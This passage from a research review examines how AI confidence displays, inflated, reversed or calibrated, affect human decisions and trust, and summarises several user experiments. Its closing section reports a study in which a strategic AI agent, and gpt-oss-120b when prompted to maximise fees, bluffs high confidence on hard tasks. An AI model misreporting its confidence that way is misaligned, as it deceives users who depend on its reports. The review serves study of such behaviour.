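A model trained on a simulated reader learns to use words as that reader interprets them. If the simulated reader takes "possible" to mean 60% but people take it to mean 30%, the model will learn to say "possible" when its estimate is 60%, and people will trust it far too little. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, give reason to expect such errors. They compared language models with human ratings of 115 expressions and found that the models often used "possible" to convey much more confidence than people would take from it. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* cites earlier work in which a model's interpretation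 of a phrase also shifted with its own belief in the statement, a problem that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to avoid by blanking out answers.

Both 2024 studies contain signs of a mismatch between simulated listeners and people. In *LACIE*, training reduced the share of right answers accepted by the simulated listener from 76% to 55%, but the share accepted by people fell only from 84% to 81%. The difference was harmless there, but it shows that the simulated listener did not predict people's reactions well.

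Band and colleagues dropped five of the 15 crowdworkers who had passed their qualification tests, and removed their ratings, because these workers' agreement with Claude 2 had fallen sharply. The five may have become careless, but the same rule would exclude careful readers who understood the text differently from Claude 2. For the fully trained model, the correlation between people's confidence and Claude 2's was 0.63, compared with 0.89 between pairs of people in a small sample.

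Real readers also think about the system itself. Some systems plan around a listener's changing knowledge, but *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), which concerns alerts in an urgent task, points out that researchers had tested them only on simulated listeners. Simulated listeners don't wonder, as a person might, whether the system has overlooked something. Someone who reads an answer without a hedge may likewise wonder whether the system is sure or just never hedges.

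Designers can avoid some of these problems by using human ratings directly. Tao, Yeh and colleagues released a large set of hedged expressions with such ratings in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), and Yeh and colleagues used it to check their simulated readers. Terranova and colleagues predicted how people would read a new expression by averaging the ratings of the most similar ones. Their predictions were off by 7.5 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for a language model they had trained for the task. This method predicts the average reading and how widely readings vary, but not which readers are like A and which are like B.

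## Effects of miscalibrated displays on decisions and trust

Several experimenters have deliberately given people an AI whose confidence didn't match its accuracy, and most found that people made worse decisions. These results seem to be evidence against inflating displayed confidence, but the experimenters made the confidence wrong in different ways.

Inflation raises the confidence an AI displays but keeps the ranking, so users can still tell stronger advice from weaker. Displayed confidence can also be unrelated to correctness, or even higher when the AI is wrong. Li and Steyvers point out that a designer can often correct the level of confidence afterwards, but usually has to change the model or its training to improve discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. An experiment tests inflation only if it changes the level and leaves discrimination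 unchanged.

### Logic puzzles with reversed confidence

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered, saw a simulated AI's answer labeled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on 10 puzzles, while people in a pilot study were right about 26% of the time. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the researchers considered the AI's confidence calibrated, but by only 2 points where they considered it miscalibrated.

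They classified each puzzle by comparing the label with the outcome:

| AI's answer | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Calibrated | Miscalibrated |
| Wrong | Miscalibrated | Calibrated |

Eight puzzles counted as calibrated and seven as miscalibrated, and the other five had medium confidence. Every participant saw all 20 in the same order.

On the seven miscalibrated puzzles, confidence was reversed rather than inflated. High confidence always came with a wrong answer and low confidence with a right one. On the eight calibrated puzzles, confidence perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones. The gap between 20 points and 2 is therefore the difference between labels that were always correct and labels that were always misleading.

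The classification also treats calibration as a property of single answers. A perfectly calibrated system is wrong on a fifth of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, and this method would classify each of those mistakes as miscalibrated. Any system, however good, would appear to harm its users on the cases classified as miscalibrated, because those cases include all its confident mistakes.

The experiment does give useful evidence about how people respond to the labels. Fregosi and colleagues measured *automation bias* with an odds ratio that compares how often people gave up a right answer after wrong advice with how often they kept it. They measured *conservatism bias* with a similar ratio that compares how often people kept a wrong answer after right advice with how often they corrected it. Lower values are better for both ratios.

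| Label | Automation bias | Conservatism bias |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

When the AI was right but its answer was labelled low confidence, people who had started with a wrong answer usually kept it. With a high label they usually corrected it, but wrong advice also misled more of the people who had started with a right answer. An inflated display would have both effects. If people and the AI made mistakes independently, the AI was right in about 74% of the cases where exactly one of them was right, so labelling every answer "high" could well have raised accuracy in this experiment.

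Fregosi and colleagues say their findings partly contrast with the 2022 result, and they warn that distorted confidence can worsen both biases. That warning is reasonable for a system that is confident about the wrong answers, but it doesn't follow for one that exaggerates its confidence in the same direction on every answer.

Participants also rated how useful the advice was on a four-point scale. High-confidence advice averaged 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. Average ratings for the calibrated and miscalibrated puzzles differed by only 0.12. A designer who used such ratings to choose a display would probably choose an overconfident one.

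### A shift of ten points

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing inflation in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, the first version of *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust*, mentioned earlier. Participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, with help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Without help, people were right 65.1% of the time. The AI's confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group, and individual scores fell within 15 points of that average.

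In the first experiment, 126 people practised on 10 photographs without feedback, answered questions about the AI, and then judged 30 more photographs. Another 126 people did the same in the second experiment, except that the researchers told them beforehand whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. This second group also saw the right answer after each practice photograph and, at the end of the practice, their own accuracy and the AI's. Neither group received feedback on the 30 main photographs.

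| AI's average confidence | Users told and given feedback | Advice adopted | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 40.5% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | No | 57.0% | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | No | 69.6% | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 points |
| 60% | Yes | 44.9% | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | Yes | 58.8% | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | Yes | 46.1% | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 points |

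*Misuse* means switching to wrong advice, and *disuse* means failing to switch to right advice. The three rates can't all be percentages of the same set of disagreements, because someone who rejected 73% of right advice and 72% of wrong advice could not have adopted 57% of the advice overall. The rates are more useful for comparing groups than as absolute figures.

Most participants in the first experiment thought the AI's confidence was appropriate. Only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident AI identified it as underconfident, and 11 of the 42 with the overconfident AI identified it as overconfident. Choosing at random among the three possible descriptions would have produced about 14 correct answers in each group. Trust hardly differed between the groups.

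Compared with the calibrated group, people with the overconfident AI adopted more advice and misused it more, while people with the underconfident AI adopted less and left more correct advice unused. The AI improved accuracy by about 5 points less in both groups than in the calibrated group. This is the clearest evidence that raising displayed confidence can make decisions worse even when users don't notice.

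The size of the loss is puzzling, though. If people and the AI made independent mistakes, they disagreed on about half the photographs. If the adoption rate is a share of those disagreements, the overconfident display led people to switch answers on about 6 more photographs in every 100, yet the gain in accuracy was 4.7 points smaller. Most of the extra switches must therefore have replaced right answers with wrong ones.

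One possible reason is that people with the calibrated AI already followed it when they were unsure, so higher displayed confidence would mainly persuade people who had good grounds for their own answer. Another is that the scores were less informative in the overconfident group. Li and colleagues don't report whether right answers had higher scores than wrong ones in any group, so changing the level of confidence may also have changed how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones.

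The "well-calibrated" AI was also calibrated only on average. If its scores were spread evenly between 55% and 85% and were unrelated to correctness, its ECE would be 0.075, compared with about 0.108 for the other two. The groups would then differ mainly in the average confidence displayed.

### When users are told about the miscalibration

In the second experiment, about three quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI correctly identified the miscalibration. Misuse of the overconfident AI fell from 41% to 32%, but disuse rose from 73% to 80%, and the gain in accuracy did not change significantly. People with the underconfident AI also did no better, although they now had good reason to treat its advice as more reliable than its displayed confidence.

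When told that the AI exaggerated its confidence, users adopted 46% of its advice, compared with 59% for the calibrated AI. An ideal user would have corrected for the exaggeration and relied on both AIs equally, so disclosure led people to overcorrect.

Trust also fell when people knew about the miscalibration. On a seven-point scale, trust in the overconfident AI's confidence scores averaged 4.92 among people who did not know about it and 4.18 among those who did. Trust in its predictions fell from 5.22 to 4.42, although the predictions were just as accurate. Trust in the calibrated AI's predictions did not change significantly. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI as they would a coworker, taking overconfidence for arrogance and underconfidence for a lack of skill.

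The wording of the disclosure may have made the reaction stronger. The researchers explained overconfidence with the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, and underconfidence with one that claims 70% but is right 90% of the time. Both examples have a gap of 20 points, twice the real gap. A participant who took either example as a description of the AI in the experiment would have corrected its figures too much. Telling people that "80% from this system has meant about 70%" might have worked better, but the experiment did not test such a message.

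The second experiment also combined disclosure with feedback, so it can't show which of the two lowered trust. Either way, the result is a reason against inflating displayed confidence, because users who discover the exaggeration may stop believing the advice as well as the confidence figure.

### Trust after a few confident mistakes

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when people see the outcome after each decision. Participants played a 60-question betting game. For each question, they saw an AI's answer and its confidence, said whether they thought the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned whether they had won. The questions had fictional premises, so participants could neither know the answers nor look them up.

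One group saw only answers that the researchers called calibrated. The others saw 10 such answers, then five miscalibrated ones, then another 45 calibrated ones. The five miscalibrated answers were either wrong with 70% to 100% confidence or right with 10% to 40% confidence.

Here too, the miscalibration was a temporary reversal, in which five answers broke the usual link between higher confidence and being right. In the normal stretches, right answers had confidence between 45% and 85% and wrong answers between 20% and 55%. These ranges overlap so little that AUROC is about 0.96. Every answer above 55% was right, and confidence averaged about 57% while 70% of the answers were right, so the "calibrated" AI was quite underconfident on average. Its users still judged 89% of its answers correctly, probably because confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so clearly and the feedback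 was so regular.

After five confidently wrong answers, the average bet was about 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the group that saw none. Dhuliawala and colleagues also compared people's bets before and after the bad answers and estimated a drop of 1.4 cents. In a further experiment, they varied the number of confidently wrong answers:

| Confidently wrong answers | Earnings per question afterwards | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements up to question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 |
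|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 cents | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 4.8 cents | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.0 cents | 5.9 cents | 5.9 cents | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 4.0 cents | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 3.7 cents | 5.5 cents | 5.5 cents | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 2.9 cents | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 72% | 84% |

A single bad answer had little effect, and the drop in bets was not statistically significant. After five or more bad answers, people largely relearned how to read the AI's confidence, and their judgements improved again towards the end, but their bets did not recover. The experiment ended before bets returned to normal, so it shows only that recovery takes more than about 45 good answers. The whole session lasted just 6.7 minutes on average, and trust might recover faster or more slowly over weeks of ordinary use.

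When the AI's confidently wrong answers were limited to trivia or to mathematics, people also bet less on the other type of question. Bets fell by an estimated 0.94 cents for the affected type and 0.53 cents for the other.

Confidently wrong answers lowered bets more than hesitant right ones did, but the difference in earnings was small. People made 4.0 cents per question after confidently wrong answers and 4.2 cents after hesitant right ones, compared with 5.2 cents in the group that saw neither. Some of the extra distrust may have been a reaction to the mistakes themselves rather than to the AI's confidence. Someone who had just seen five wrong answers would on average have seen the AI get 7 of its first 15 questions right, compared with 12 for someone who had just seen five hesitant right answers. Hesitant right answers lowered bets even though they made the AI look more accurate.

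This experiment didn't use an inflated display, but inflation makes confident mistakes more common. Among the 100 invented pieces of advice at the start of this report, one wrong answer had an honest estimate above 90%, and doubling the log-odds raises that number to nine. If users learn the outcomes and react as these participants did, they could lose some of the trust in the AI that the exaggeration was meant to create.

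### Drift in people's own confidence

Displayed confidence can also change how people judge their own ability. In the *As Confidence Aligns* experiment, 270 people used census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time and its confidence averaged 80.4%, while people working alone were right about 64% of the time.

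People's average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's average during the middle stage and stayed closer in the last stage, when the AI was gone. This happened whether the AI advised people, shared the decision with them or decided while they watched. Immediate feedback weakened the effect, and people who received it were not significantly closer to the AI's confidence in the last stage than in the first.

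Moving towards the AI's 80% confidence made self-assessment worse for most participants. During the middle stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so this shift took their confidence further from their accuracy. The 25 who were overconfident and more confident than the AI benefited from moving down. Before working with the AI, more accurate people tended to be slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but this relationship was no longer detectable in the later stages.

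Among people who made the final decision themselves, those whose confidence in their own answers was less well calibrated rejected more of the AI's correct advice and were less accurate overall. They also followed less of its wrong advice, as would be expected if overconfidence made them stick to their answers.

The AI in this experiment was close to calibrated, so even an accurate display can cause people's confidence in themselves to drift towards the AI's. People seem to have treated the AI's 80% confidence in its own answers as information about their own accuracy. An inflated figure would give them a higher level to drift towards, though the experiment didn't test one. The researchers suggest using the effect deliberately, by pairing overconfident people with an AI that displays lower confidence.

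No group worked without an AI throughout, so some of the change may have other causes. Confidence could have risen with practice, although accuracy did not. Confidence tended to fall in people who started out more confident than the AI and rise in those who started out less confident. This fits the researchers' explanation, but extreme first measurements are often less extreme when repeated. *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration*, a study of diagnostic decisions, likewise concludes that handing parts of a decision to an AI distorts people's confidence calibration.

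### Why inflation helped in 2022

The experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which inflated confidence improved decisions, differed from these in several ways:

| Experiment | Change to the AI's confidence | AI alone | People alone | Feedback on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings, 2022 | Higher, same ranking | 90% | 64% | None |
| City photographs, 2022 | Higher, same ranking | 88% | 71% | None |
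| City photographs, 2024 | Average 10 points higher or lower, ranking not reported | 70% | 65% | None, or during practice only |
| Logic puzzles, 2026 | Reversed on seven puzzles | 50% | 26% | None described |
| Betting game, 2023 | Reversed on five or so questions | 70% | No knowledge to use | After every question |

Inflating an AI's displayed confidence preserves the ranking of its confidence levels. The puzzle and betting game experiments changed that ranking, so their results can't contradict the gains found in 2022. Dhuliawala and colleagues also distinguish their own study from the earlier one, which they note did not look at effects over time.

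The two experiments with city photographs are more comparable, and the adviser's accuracy is the most likely reason their results differ. By the earlier estimate, ten extra switches to the AI's answer in the 2022 task would add a net five or so right answers. In the 2024 task, assuming the person and the AI made mistakes independently, the AI was right in only about 56% of the cases where exactly one of them was right, so ten extra switches would add a net of about one. With so little to gain, inflating the AI's displayed confidence does harm if it persuades people mainly where their own judgement is good.

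Feedback can't explain that difference, because neither the 2022 participants nor those in the first 2024 experiment received any. The lack of feedback does help explain why the 2022 participants didn't penalize the AI for inflated confidence. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with chatbots that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. With feedback after each conversation, people learned to follow the reliable chatbot more often than the one that was always wrong (67% against 21%). Without feedback, the chatbot that was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, and the reliable one 38%. If people can't detect a chatbot that is always wrong without feedback, they are unlikely to notice when an AI displays 94% confidence instead of 80%.

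Stakes are a weaker explanation. Fregosi and colleagues argue that distorted confidence is more dangerous where decisions matter, but all these experiments involved puzzles, photographs or stakes of a few cents. In the loan experiment described earlier, Wang and colleagues found that people relied more on their own judgement when mistakes cost more. At higher stakes, there might therefore be more underuse of the AI for inflated confidence to correct, but each confident mistake would also do more damage.

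Duration could matter more. The 2022 sessions were short, but a longer one might have changed little because participants had no outcomes to learn from. In a workplace, people use the same system for months and learn at least some of the outcomes. None of these experiments tested an inflated display with an intact ranking under those conditions, so it is unknown how long the 2022 gains would last.

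## Whether users learn to correct a distorted display

Users who see whether an AI's answers were right can learn how well its displayed confidence matches its accuracy. If the display inflates 80% to 94%, they may learn to read 94% as 80%. Li and Steyvers tested this kind of learning in their moving-dots experiment.

Each of the 200 participants saw 50 answers from an AI that was right half the time. They judged whether each answer was right and immediately found out whether they had judged correctly, earning one cent if they had. Nobody told them how accurate the AI was. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four displays:

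| Display | Typical confidence, AI right | Typical confidence, AI wrong | Users' accuracy, first 10 answers | Users' accuracy, last 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

The overconfident display misled people at first. They accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers among the first ten, but only 19% among the last ten. By then they also recognised 92% of its right answers and judged the AI as well as people with the standard display did.

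The reversed display was much harder for users to learn to correct. Over the last 20 answers, 44% of the people who saw it were still no more than 60% accurate, compared with fewer than 15% for each of the other displays. On average, these people ended up ignoring the displayed confidence.

The experiment made learning easy. Right and wrong answers rarely had similar confidence, so someone who used the displayed confidence perfectly would have been 97% accurate. Even the standard display wasn't calibrated in the usual sense, because an answer displayed at 70% was right more than 99% of the time. An ordinary AI's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less clearly, so its users have less to learn from.

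### How people learn the correction

Li and Steyvers explain the improvement by changes in baseline trust b and sensitivity w, the two quantities in their log-odds formula for how people read displayed confidence. After each answer, the user compares the outcome g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, with v, the probability she had given the AI of being right. The difference, g − v, is her *prediction error*. She then updates both quantities:

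$$b \leftarrow b + \eta_b\,(g-v), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \eta_w\,(g-v)\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

Here c is the displayed confidence, and the learning rates η set the size of each step. This is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists first used to explain conditioning. A surprising outcome at 50% confidence changes only baseline trust, because the log-odds of 50% are zero. At 90%, the same surprise also changes sensitivity substantially.

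With the overconfident display, the average learning rate for baseline trust was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.29 after a right one. For sensitivity to differences in confidence, the average rate was 0.05 after a wrong answer and 0.55 after a right one. Mistakes therefore mainly lowered general trust, while people learned from confident right answers to pay more attention to differences in confidence.

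The table follows a typical user of that display, starting from b = 0.62 and w = 0.55. The AI first gives a wrong answer at 70% confidence, then a right one at 90%. The last row uses the average fitted values after 50 answers.

| Stage | b | w | Reads 50% as | Reads 90% as | Believes the AI above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.62 | 0.55 | 65% | 86% | 24% |
| After a wrong answer at 70% | 0.28 | 0.52 | 57% | 80% | 37% |
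| After a right answer at 90% | 0.33 | 0.75 | 58% | 88% | 39% |
| After 50 answers | −1.9 | 2.8 | 13% | 99% | 66% |

The last column gives the displayed confidence at which the user starts to think the AI is more likely right than wrong. It rises from 24% to 66%, while the best cut-off was about 75%.

People who saw the standard display ended with a cut-off of about 48%. The overconfident display raised every figure by 1 on the log-odds scale, and people who saw it ended with a cut-off about 0.8 higher on that scale than the standard group's. They had therefore corrected for roughly three quarters of the distortion in an experiment that took about nine minutes.

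### What learning does to an inflated display

The inflation formula of Vodrahalli and colleagues also has two adjustable numbers, α and β. It turns the log-odds A of the AI's recommended answer into αA + β. A user can reverse this exactly by learning a sensitivity of 1/α and a baseline trust of −β/α. For example, if the display doubles the log-odds, 80% appears as 94%, and a user with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a baseline trust of zero reads it as 80% again.

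The user in the earlier example, who halves the AI's log-odds, rightly switches to the AI's answer when the display shows 94%. If she learns that 94% means 80% but still underweights the AI, she goes back to keeping her own answer, as she would with the honest display.

She might instead learn from the results of her own decisions. The inflated display already leads her to the right choice in this case, so the results give her no reason to change. But similar experience would teach a user of the honest display to stop halving the log-odds, and that user would eventually decide equally well. In both cases the inflated display loses its advantage over the honest one, unless the learning is incomplete.

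A designer could respond by inflating the figures again, but users could then learn the new rule too. Repeated doubling of the log-odds soon runs out of room:

| Honest estimate | Doubled once | Doubled twice | Doubled three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |
| 80% | 94% | 99.6% | 99.998% |
| 95% | 99.7% | 99.999% | over 99.9999% |

After the second doubling, a display that rounds to whole percentages shows 100% for undistorted estimates of both 80% and 95%, so users can no longer tell them apart. Repeated doubling also harms new users. An experienced user may have learned to discount a displayed 99.6%, but someone who starts using the system that day will probably think an answer is almost certain when it has a one-in-five chance of being wrong.

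Experience gives users no reason to discount a calibrated adjustment. If a display merges several estimates into their average, for example, the outcomes match the displayed figure.

### Incomplete correction when people have their own view

Participants in the moving-dots experiment only had to learn how to interpret the AI. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) studied people who also had to weigh advice against their own judgement. Their 89 participants estimated which direction dots were moving and stated their confidence. They then saw an artificial adviser's estimate and confidence, gave a final answer, and saw the correct direction. Each participant completed 54 rounds with each of seven advisers.

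One adviser was as accurate as the participant but 20 percentage points more confident on average. An ideal user would have learned to scale down this adviser's confidence. The 46 participants in the first experiment did scale it down, but the fitted model implies they made only about 40% of the ideal correction. An adviser's average confidence affected its influence about twice as much as it should have.

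Feedback didn't eliminate underreliance either. Participants moved 36% of the way towards the advice on average, although the advisers were about as accurate as the participants and moving halfway would have been reasonable. Inflating the displayed confidence could therefore keep some of its effect, and there was still some underreliance for it to correct. But the benefit to accuracy was small at best. People fell 3 points short of the ideal with the more confident adviser and 4 points short with an adviser that matched them in every respect.

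In a second experiment, Zonca and colleagues told participants beforehand their own accuracy and average confidence and those of each adviser. This didn't bring the participants' use of advice significantly closer to the ideal. The researchers conclude that people have trouble applying what they know about an adviser to a particular case.

People can have the same trouble when they have no view of their own. In *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers* (Stanciu and Fiser, 2022), 60 people watched pairs of fictitious human players sort pictures 120 times. Participants saw each player's answer and confidence, then the right answer. They then placed 60 bets without feedback, relying only on the two players' conflicting answers.

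In the main test, both players were equally accurate, but one was well calibrated and the other was consistently underconfident or overconfident. Participants could have corrected for this by adding or subtracting about 15 points, but they didn't. When one player was underconfident, participants shifted about 4 points in the wrong direction, favouring the calibrated player. When one was overconfident, there was no consistent shift.

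The participants had been paying attention, since they learned which player was more accurate, but they didn't learn to correct what each player's confidence meant. When two players were equally confident but one was more accurate, they favoured the more accurate player by about 13 points, close to the ideal 15. The result may differ from that of the moving-dots experiment because these participants only watched during the learning stage. They didn't have to predict whether each answer was right, so they had fewer errors of their own to learn from. The players' confidence also appeared on a scale labelled in words, which may have made a 15-point error hard to notice.

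### When a distortion might last

An inflated display is most likely to keep its effect if users never learn the outcomes. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) asked 377 people to guess strangers' weights from photographs with help from a fictional adviser. The adviser was either about 95% or about 30% confident, and was either right on all five photographs or wrong on all five.

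Without feedback, people moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 60% of the way towards an unsure one's. The adviser's accuracy made no difference to how far they moved. With free feedback, the adviser's influence depended on their accuracy, and their confidence had no significant effect.

Other participants could exchange one of the lottery tickets they earned in the task for feedback. Of those with an unsure adviser, 53% did so at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. Users may therefore take longer to discover that an AI system's displayed confidence is inflated, because they see less need to check an answer that looks certain.

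But people can sometimes learn without feedback. In Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, 46 people made 500 judgements about which of two boxes held more dots, with advice from four simulated advisers. All four sounded confident half the time, but only two were more likely to be right when they sounded confident. These two had more influence on participants, as did the more accurate advisers. The results did not differ reliably with or without feedback on each judgement.

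Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people use their own confidence in place of feedback. If someone is sure of her answer and an adviser disagrees, she concludes that the adviser is probably wrong. Users could also detect an AI's inflated confidence this way, though slowly. Suppose a user is right on 90% of the questions she feels sure about, and an AI displays 94% confidence on answers that are right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 74% of these questions instead of the 85% she should expect. She would need to see about 50 such answers to distinguish the gap from chance. If she and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, they will agree more often and she may never notice the inflation.

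This method also requires users to know when they are right. Jones and colleagues found that a chatbot that was always wrong remained persuasive without feedback, but they had chosen questions that misled people. In a preliminary test, people answered 47% of the questions correctly but were 64% confident on average. Each participant in the main experiments also had only five conversations, compared with 500 judgements in the dot-counting task.

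Rare errors slow learning even when feedback is immediate. If the display shows 99.7% when the honest figure is 95%, a user who has seen 20 such answers still has a 36% chance of having seen no mistakes. An honest 80% displayed as 94% is easier to detect, because the user should expect about four mistakes in 20 answers, compared with one in the first case.

Delayed feedback is likely to have a similar effect. A loan may take years to default, and by then the lender may have replaced the system or forgotten what confidence it displayed. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when outcomes are delayed, but they gave only immediate feedback.

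Someone who uses several AI systems has to learn a separate correction for each, and an update to any of them can make the old correction wrong. Participants in the study by Zonca and colleagues needed about 18 rounds to settle into a way of using each new adviser, and even then their correction was incomplete. They also worked with one adviser at a time, whereas a person who switches between several systems during a day would have to remember which correction applies to each.

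When users rarely learn the outcomes, they keep responding to an inflated confidence figure. Inflation is also riskier in this case, because they have little chance to notice if it leads them to follow wrong advice.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

No published field study appears to have followed users of a deliberately adjusted AI confidence display over months or years. The closest evidence on whether people correct a persistent distortion comes from the stock market, where analysts' recommendations tend to be too favourable. In *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar used New York Stock Exchange trading records to compare how large and small traders responded to these recommendations.

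Large traders, mostly institutions, corrected for the bias in analysts' recommendations. They showed no unusual reaction to "buy" and sold on "hold". Small traders, mostly individuals, took the recommendations at face value, buying on "buy" and doing nothing on "hold", and lost money as a result. Experience may explain part of the difference, but institutions also have more money at stake and more resources for checking analysts' records. The result suggests that a distortion can still influence the public even when professionals correct for it.

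A skewed probability can remain in public use, as it has in weather forecasts. Bickel and Kim, in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked 14 months of forecasts for 42 places in the United States. The forecasts overstated the chance of rain or snow overall, especially from April to September, and were poorly calibrated below 30% and above 90%. Viewers had unusually good feedback because they could compare the forecasts with the weather every day, but the study didn't examine whether they had learned to discount a forecast of rain.

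## When the party setting the display has other interests

The case for adjusting displayed confidence assumes that the designer wants the user to decide well. A company that charges for each task its AI takes on earns more when people rely on the AI, whether or not that is a good decision. It could use the same kind of formula as Vodrahalli and colleagues but fit it to sales instead of accuracy.

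### The Confidence Game

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task. The agent knows whether its chance of success is 85% (an easy task) or 15% (a hard one), and reports "high" or "low" confidence. Success is worth 1. The user can pay 0.10 to delegate the task, or do it herself at a cost of 0.50 and be certain to succeed.

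| Task | Agent's chance of success | User's average payoff if she delegates | User's payoff if she does it herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 85% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Hard | 15% | 0.05 | 0.50 |

She should therefore delegate only if the chance of success is above 60%. The agent keeps its fee even when it fails.

The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic. A strategic agent reports whatever earns it the most. She also doesn't know how able the agent is. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one only 20%. She sees how the agent performs only if she delegates a task to it. The game has two rounds, so a strategic agent weighs its fee in the first round against its chance of getting work in the second.

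Honest reporting is not an equilibrium (a situation in which neither side could do better by acting differently). If the user believes every report, she takes "high" to mean an 85% chance of success. When such a task fails, she blames bad luck, since an honest agent that reports "high" also fails 15% of the time. An agent with a hard task can then report "high" and collect the fee without losing her trust. In the last round, the agent has no later work to lose, so a strategic agent reports "high" whenever that gets it the task.

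Once the user expects some bluffing, a failure after a "high" report counts against the agent. If she trusts the agent enough to delegate again even after a failure, it should bluff on every hard task. If one failure would lose it the next task, a bluff earns today's fee for certain and loses tomorrow's with 85% probability. The agent should then always bluff if it values today's fee at more than 0.85 times tomorrow's. A more patient agent bluffs only some of the time. It can't stop altogether, because the user would go back to excusing its failures and it could again bluff without risking future fees.

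Under-reporting can also pay, but only if the user has come to read the reports backwards. Suppose she thinks that 20% of agents are honest and that half of all tasks are easy. She expects strategic agents to report "low" on every easy task and "high" on three quarters of the hard ones. Out of 100 tasks, she then expects:

| Report | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
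| High | 10 | 30 | 32.5% |
| Low | 40 | 20 | 61.7% |

When the user delegates after a report of "low" confidence, a strategic agent with an easy task reports "low" to get the work. A strategic agent with a hard task may report "high" so that the user rejects it and never sees it fail. Arghal and colleagues prove that agents under-report on easy tasks only if the user believes honest agents are a minority, because honest agents always report "high" on easy tasks.

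### A language model as the agent

Arghal and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, a language model that OpenAI released for anyone to download, as the agent and a mathematical rule in place of a human user. They told the model the payoffs, the user's beliefs about it and its true chance of success, so a false report couldn't come from misjudging its own ability. They tested 100 combinations of user beliefs and weights on the first fee, and collected 3,999 valid first-round reports.

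The model reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks and low confidence on about 2% of the easy ones. It bluffed 72% of the time in cases where, under the theory, it should always have bluffed. Its stated expectations suggest that it did not bluff more often because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

The model was told in its prompt that it was strategic, that its report need not match the truth and that it should maximise its payoff. The result therefore shows how the model behaves when told to pursue the fee, not whether it would exaggerate without such instructions. Across five versions of the prompt, the model bluffed on 56% to 86% of hard tasks, and the rate was lowest when it had to estimate its payoffs under both reports before choosing.

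In another test, the model had to estimate its chances of correctly answering multiple-choice math questions. The researchers asked each question once on its own and once as part of the game.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Average confidence when right, minus when wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy of answers given at least 90% confidence | 86.8% | 74.0% |

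Average confidence rose by less than four points, but the model's confidence became a much poorer guide to which answers were right. In the game, the model reported exactly 100% confidence more than half the time. Unlike the inflation formula of Vodrahalli and colleagues, it often gave strong and weak answers the same figure. Its accuracy also fell, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify.

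### What the user loses

If half of all tasks are easy and every agent bluffs at the measured rates, the user sees about 77 "high" reports in 100 tasks, 49 on easy tasks and 28 on hard ones. With an honest agent, she would gain 0.25 on each of the 50 easy tasks by delegating, or 12.5 in total. If she believes the strategic agent, she gains about 12.3 on the easy tasks but loses 12.6 on the hard ones, leaving her slightly worse off than if she had done every task herself.

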